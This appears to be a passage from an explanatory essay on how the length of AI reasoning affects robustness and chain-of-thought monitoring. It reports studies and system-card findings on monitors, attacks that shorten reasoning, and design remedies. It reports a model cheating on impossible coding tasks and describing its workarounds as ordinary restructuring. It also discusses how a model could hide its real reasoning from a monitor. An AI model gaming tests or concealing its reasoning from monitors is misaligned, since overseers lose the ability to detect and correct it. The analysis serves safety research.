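In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit when they forced smaller open models to think for longer. The effect reversed when outsiders could read the intermediate steps, presumably because a longer text has more places for harmful content to appear. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust.

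A model can also learn to write less and resist manipulation better. OpenAI's developer guide for *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 model, reports stronger results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of attempts to plant malicious instructions in outside content, up from 96.23 percent. OpenAI had trained Astra against automated attacks of this kind. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that a model can keep checking while writing less if training rewards the checks.

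### Is short reasoning harder to monitor?

Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to read a model's chain of thought and flag misbehaviour. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict some property of the model's actions, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) introduced a set of tests for it. The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of other cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80 percent of cheating and clears 95 percent of honest work scores 0.76, while random guessing scores 0.25.

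Nobody can directly observe whether a hint influenced an answer, so some of the tests compare the model's behaviour with and without the hint. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 25 percent of the time without a hint and 85 percent of the time when a hint points to it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, so a good monitor should flag at least 71 percent of the answers that match the hint.

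Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that monitorability was generally low when the chains were short. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and final answers. Reinforcement learning itself had not materially reduced monitorability, but they named length penalties among several reasons to expect it to decline.

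OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although it did better in OpenAI's alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags came from a monitor that relied on the chain of thought, part of that drop could be because the monitor had less evidence to work with.

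OpenAI separated the effect of length from other changes by running both models at several effort settings and comparing chains of thought of similar length. Most of the gap came from Astra's chains being shorter. They often left out evidence the monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when the two models' chains were equally long. One of those tests used impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating.

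Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of misbehaviour when the chain contains reasoning and 30 percent when it is empty. If the share of empty chains rises from 5 to 40 percent, the overall catch rate falls from 87 to 66 percent, even though the remaining chains are as informative as before.

In two other tests, the gap remained at longer matched lengths. In one, the model diagnosed patients, and some prompts included the patient's own opinion. This opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of it. Among short chains on the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, whereas Sol more openly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment.

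Developers should not compare models by the name of an effort setting, because the same name can correspond to different chain lengths. At "medium", Astra's chains are much shorter than Sol's, which makes Astra's disadvantage look especially large.

Matching chains by length does not show why they became shorter. Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so it needs less text, and its chains might have become shorter even if the reward had not changed. Astra is also better at controlling what its chain of thought contains, which an earlier OpenAI study found models did poorly, especially over long chains.

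A third possible cause is the design of the network. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can repeat layers to do more computation without writing it down. OpenAI is confident that this did not cause the increased control over the chain of thought. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the design is as unrelated to the loss of monitorability as OpenAI claims. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further.

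The case against length pressure is therefore plausible but indirect. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a length penalty and one without, and compare how well the same monitor could read them on the same tasks.

### Can outsiders change how much a model thinks?

A learned stopping rule depends on the model's input, so anyone who writes part of that input can influence when the model stops. Zaremba and colleagues found that some inputs made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which left it considerably easier to manipulate. The larger o1-preview was much less susceptible to this.

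Models also sometimes fell into long, unproductive loops. At all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often among the 5 percent of responses with the most reasoning than among typical responses. This does not prove that the extra reasoning did harm, because the hardest cases may have produced the longest responses. But reasoning at length clearly does not guarantee that a model is working on the right problem.

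Wasted reasoning also costs money. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists $50 per million output tokens and a limit of 128,000 output tokens. A 2,000-token response costs 10 cents, while one that reaches the limit costs $6.40.

There is less evidence about outsiders who cause a router to send requests to a weaker model, but the mistakes a router makes without interference suggest how much damage they could do. In the routing test by Fang and colleagues, such mistakes left accuracy on AIME problems at 16.7 percent, compared with 28.0 percent for the reasoning model alone. An outsider who could make every problem look easy would lower accuracy to the weaker model's 11.3 percent. The weaker model might also be easier to manipulate, as o1-mini was.

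### Floors and caps

The most direct remedy for a model that checks too little is to have the software enforce a minimum amount of computation for safety checks, regardless of the control policy. Like the hardwired interrupts proposed for learning systems, this minimum works because training on reward cannot remove it. Tests by Zaremba and colleagues support the approach, since o1-preview was clearly weakest at the lowest level of reasoning. The middle three levels were about equally resistant to direct attack, so much of the benefit may come from avoiding very short reasoning.

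At Astra's price, an extra 500 tokens would add 2.5 cents to each request, or $25,000 per million requests. A developer could save most of this by applying the floor only to risky requests, but would then need a way to recognise them, which an outsider might fool. A floor also cannot ensure that the model uses the tokens for checking. It would help little if the policy were ambiguous or the model's safety training were weak, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that it could do harm where outsiders can read the reasoning.

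A floor can also help monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes replacing a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model can be about as capable and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". This replacement isn't possible for tasks that only the largest model can do.

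Hard budgets address the opposite problem. The 128,000-token limit guarantees that no single response from Astra costs more than $6.40 in output, however badly the model misjudges the task. An agent that makes 200 calls could still spend $1,280, so it needs a budget for the whole task. A cap also interrupts legitimate work on hard problems and does not prevent waste below the limit. If a distraction uses up the budget before the model has considered whether a request is safe, the cap stops it from checking, so the safety check should have its own reserved budget.

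### Audits, logs and separate rewards

A developer can rerun a random sample of briefly answered requests with full reasoning and compare the results to see what the model loses by stopping early. This provides evidence about reasoning the model would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a model answers a million requests briefly, and brevity causes an error in one of every 200. Auditing 1 percent of them would reveal about 50 errors. If full reasoning takes ten times as many tokens, the audit adds 10 percent to the original computation. But if brevity causes serious harm only once in 100,000 requests, the same audit has only about a 10 percent chance of finding a case. It also misses any error that full reasoning would repeat.

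The closest published evidence comes from Guan and colleagues, who asked models follow-up questions after a task and gave the new chain of thought to the monitor. Monitorability improved substantially in many of their tests, though they call the finding preliminary. Follow-up questions take less computation than repeating the whole task, but a model's later explanation may not describe how it reached its original answer.

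Logging control outputs takes even fewer resources. The software can record how long the model thought, which model handled the request and what an agent deleted from memory. Zaremba and colleagues note that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. But in most of their other attacks the amount of reasoning hardly changed, so such a monitor would have missed them. It would also produce false alarms, because many easy requests need very little thought.

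A log can record the quality of the reasoning as well as its length. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate chains of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain all the reasoning a person would need to reach the answer). Pressure for brevity seems more likely to reduce coverage than legibility. The researchers intend the ratings to complement stress tests, not replace them, because a deliberately misleading model could defeat the ratings.

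OpenAI goes further and monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company, which it says has a "significant compute cost". The monitor has access to both actions and reasoning. Actions alone often reveal highly destructive behavior, but they rarely show whether poor work was deliberate. OpenAI has also released many of its monitorability tests and added results for older models to their system cards, which makes a gradual decline in monitorability easier to notice.

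Designers can also reward accuracy and low token use separately, so that saving tokens never makes up for a worse answer. Separate rewards are not enough by themselves. L1 has them, but its correctness term covers only mathematics, so the reward does not discourage a model from answering a harmful request.

Zeng and colleagues tried a broader approach, training models on pairs of general responses in which the preferred one was both shorter and better. Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 19.3 percent shorter on standard mathematics tests without losing accuracy, and its share of safe responses fell by 3.8 points instead of 10. In two other models, that share rose from 30.5 to 34.8 percent and from 71.5 to 82.2 percent. However, the reductions in length were smaller and less reliable. On two sets of harder AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's reasoning grew by 4.5 and 6.7 percent, and the model solved one fewer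 of the 30 problems in each.

Even a broad reward misses whatever the designer does not measure, and monitorability is especially hard to include. If a designer rewards a chain of thought for looking informative, the model may learn to write text that passes the monitor while its real reasoning happens elsewhere. OpenAI is looking for ways to encourage monitorability without creating that incentive, and is also investigating monitors that read the network's internal activity, which would not depend on how much the model writes.
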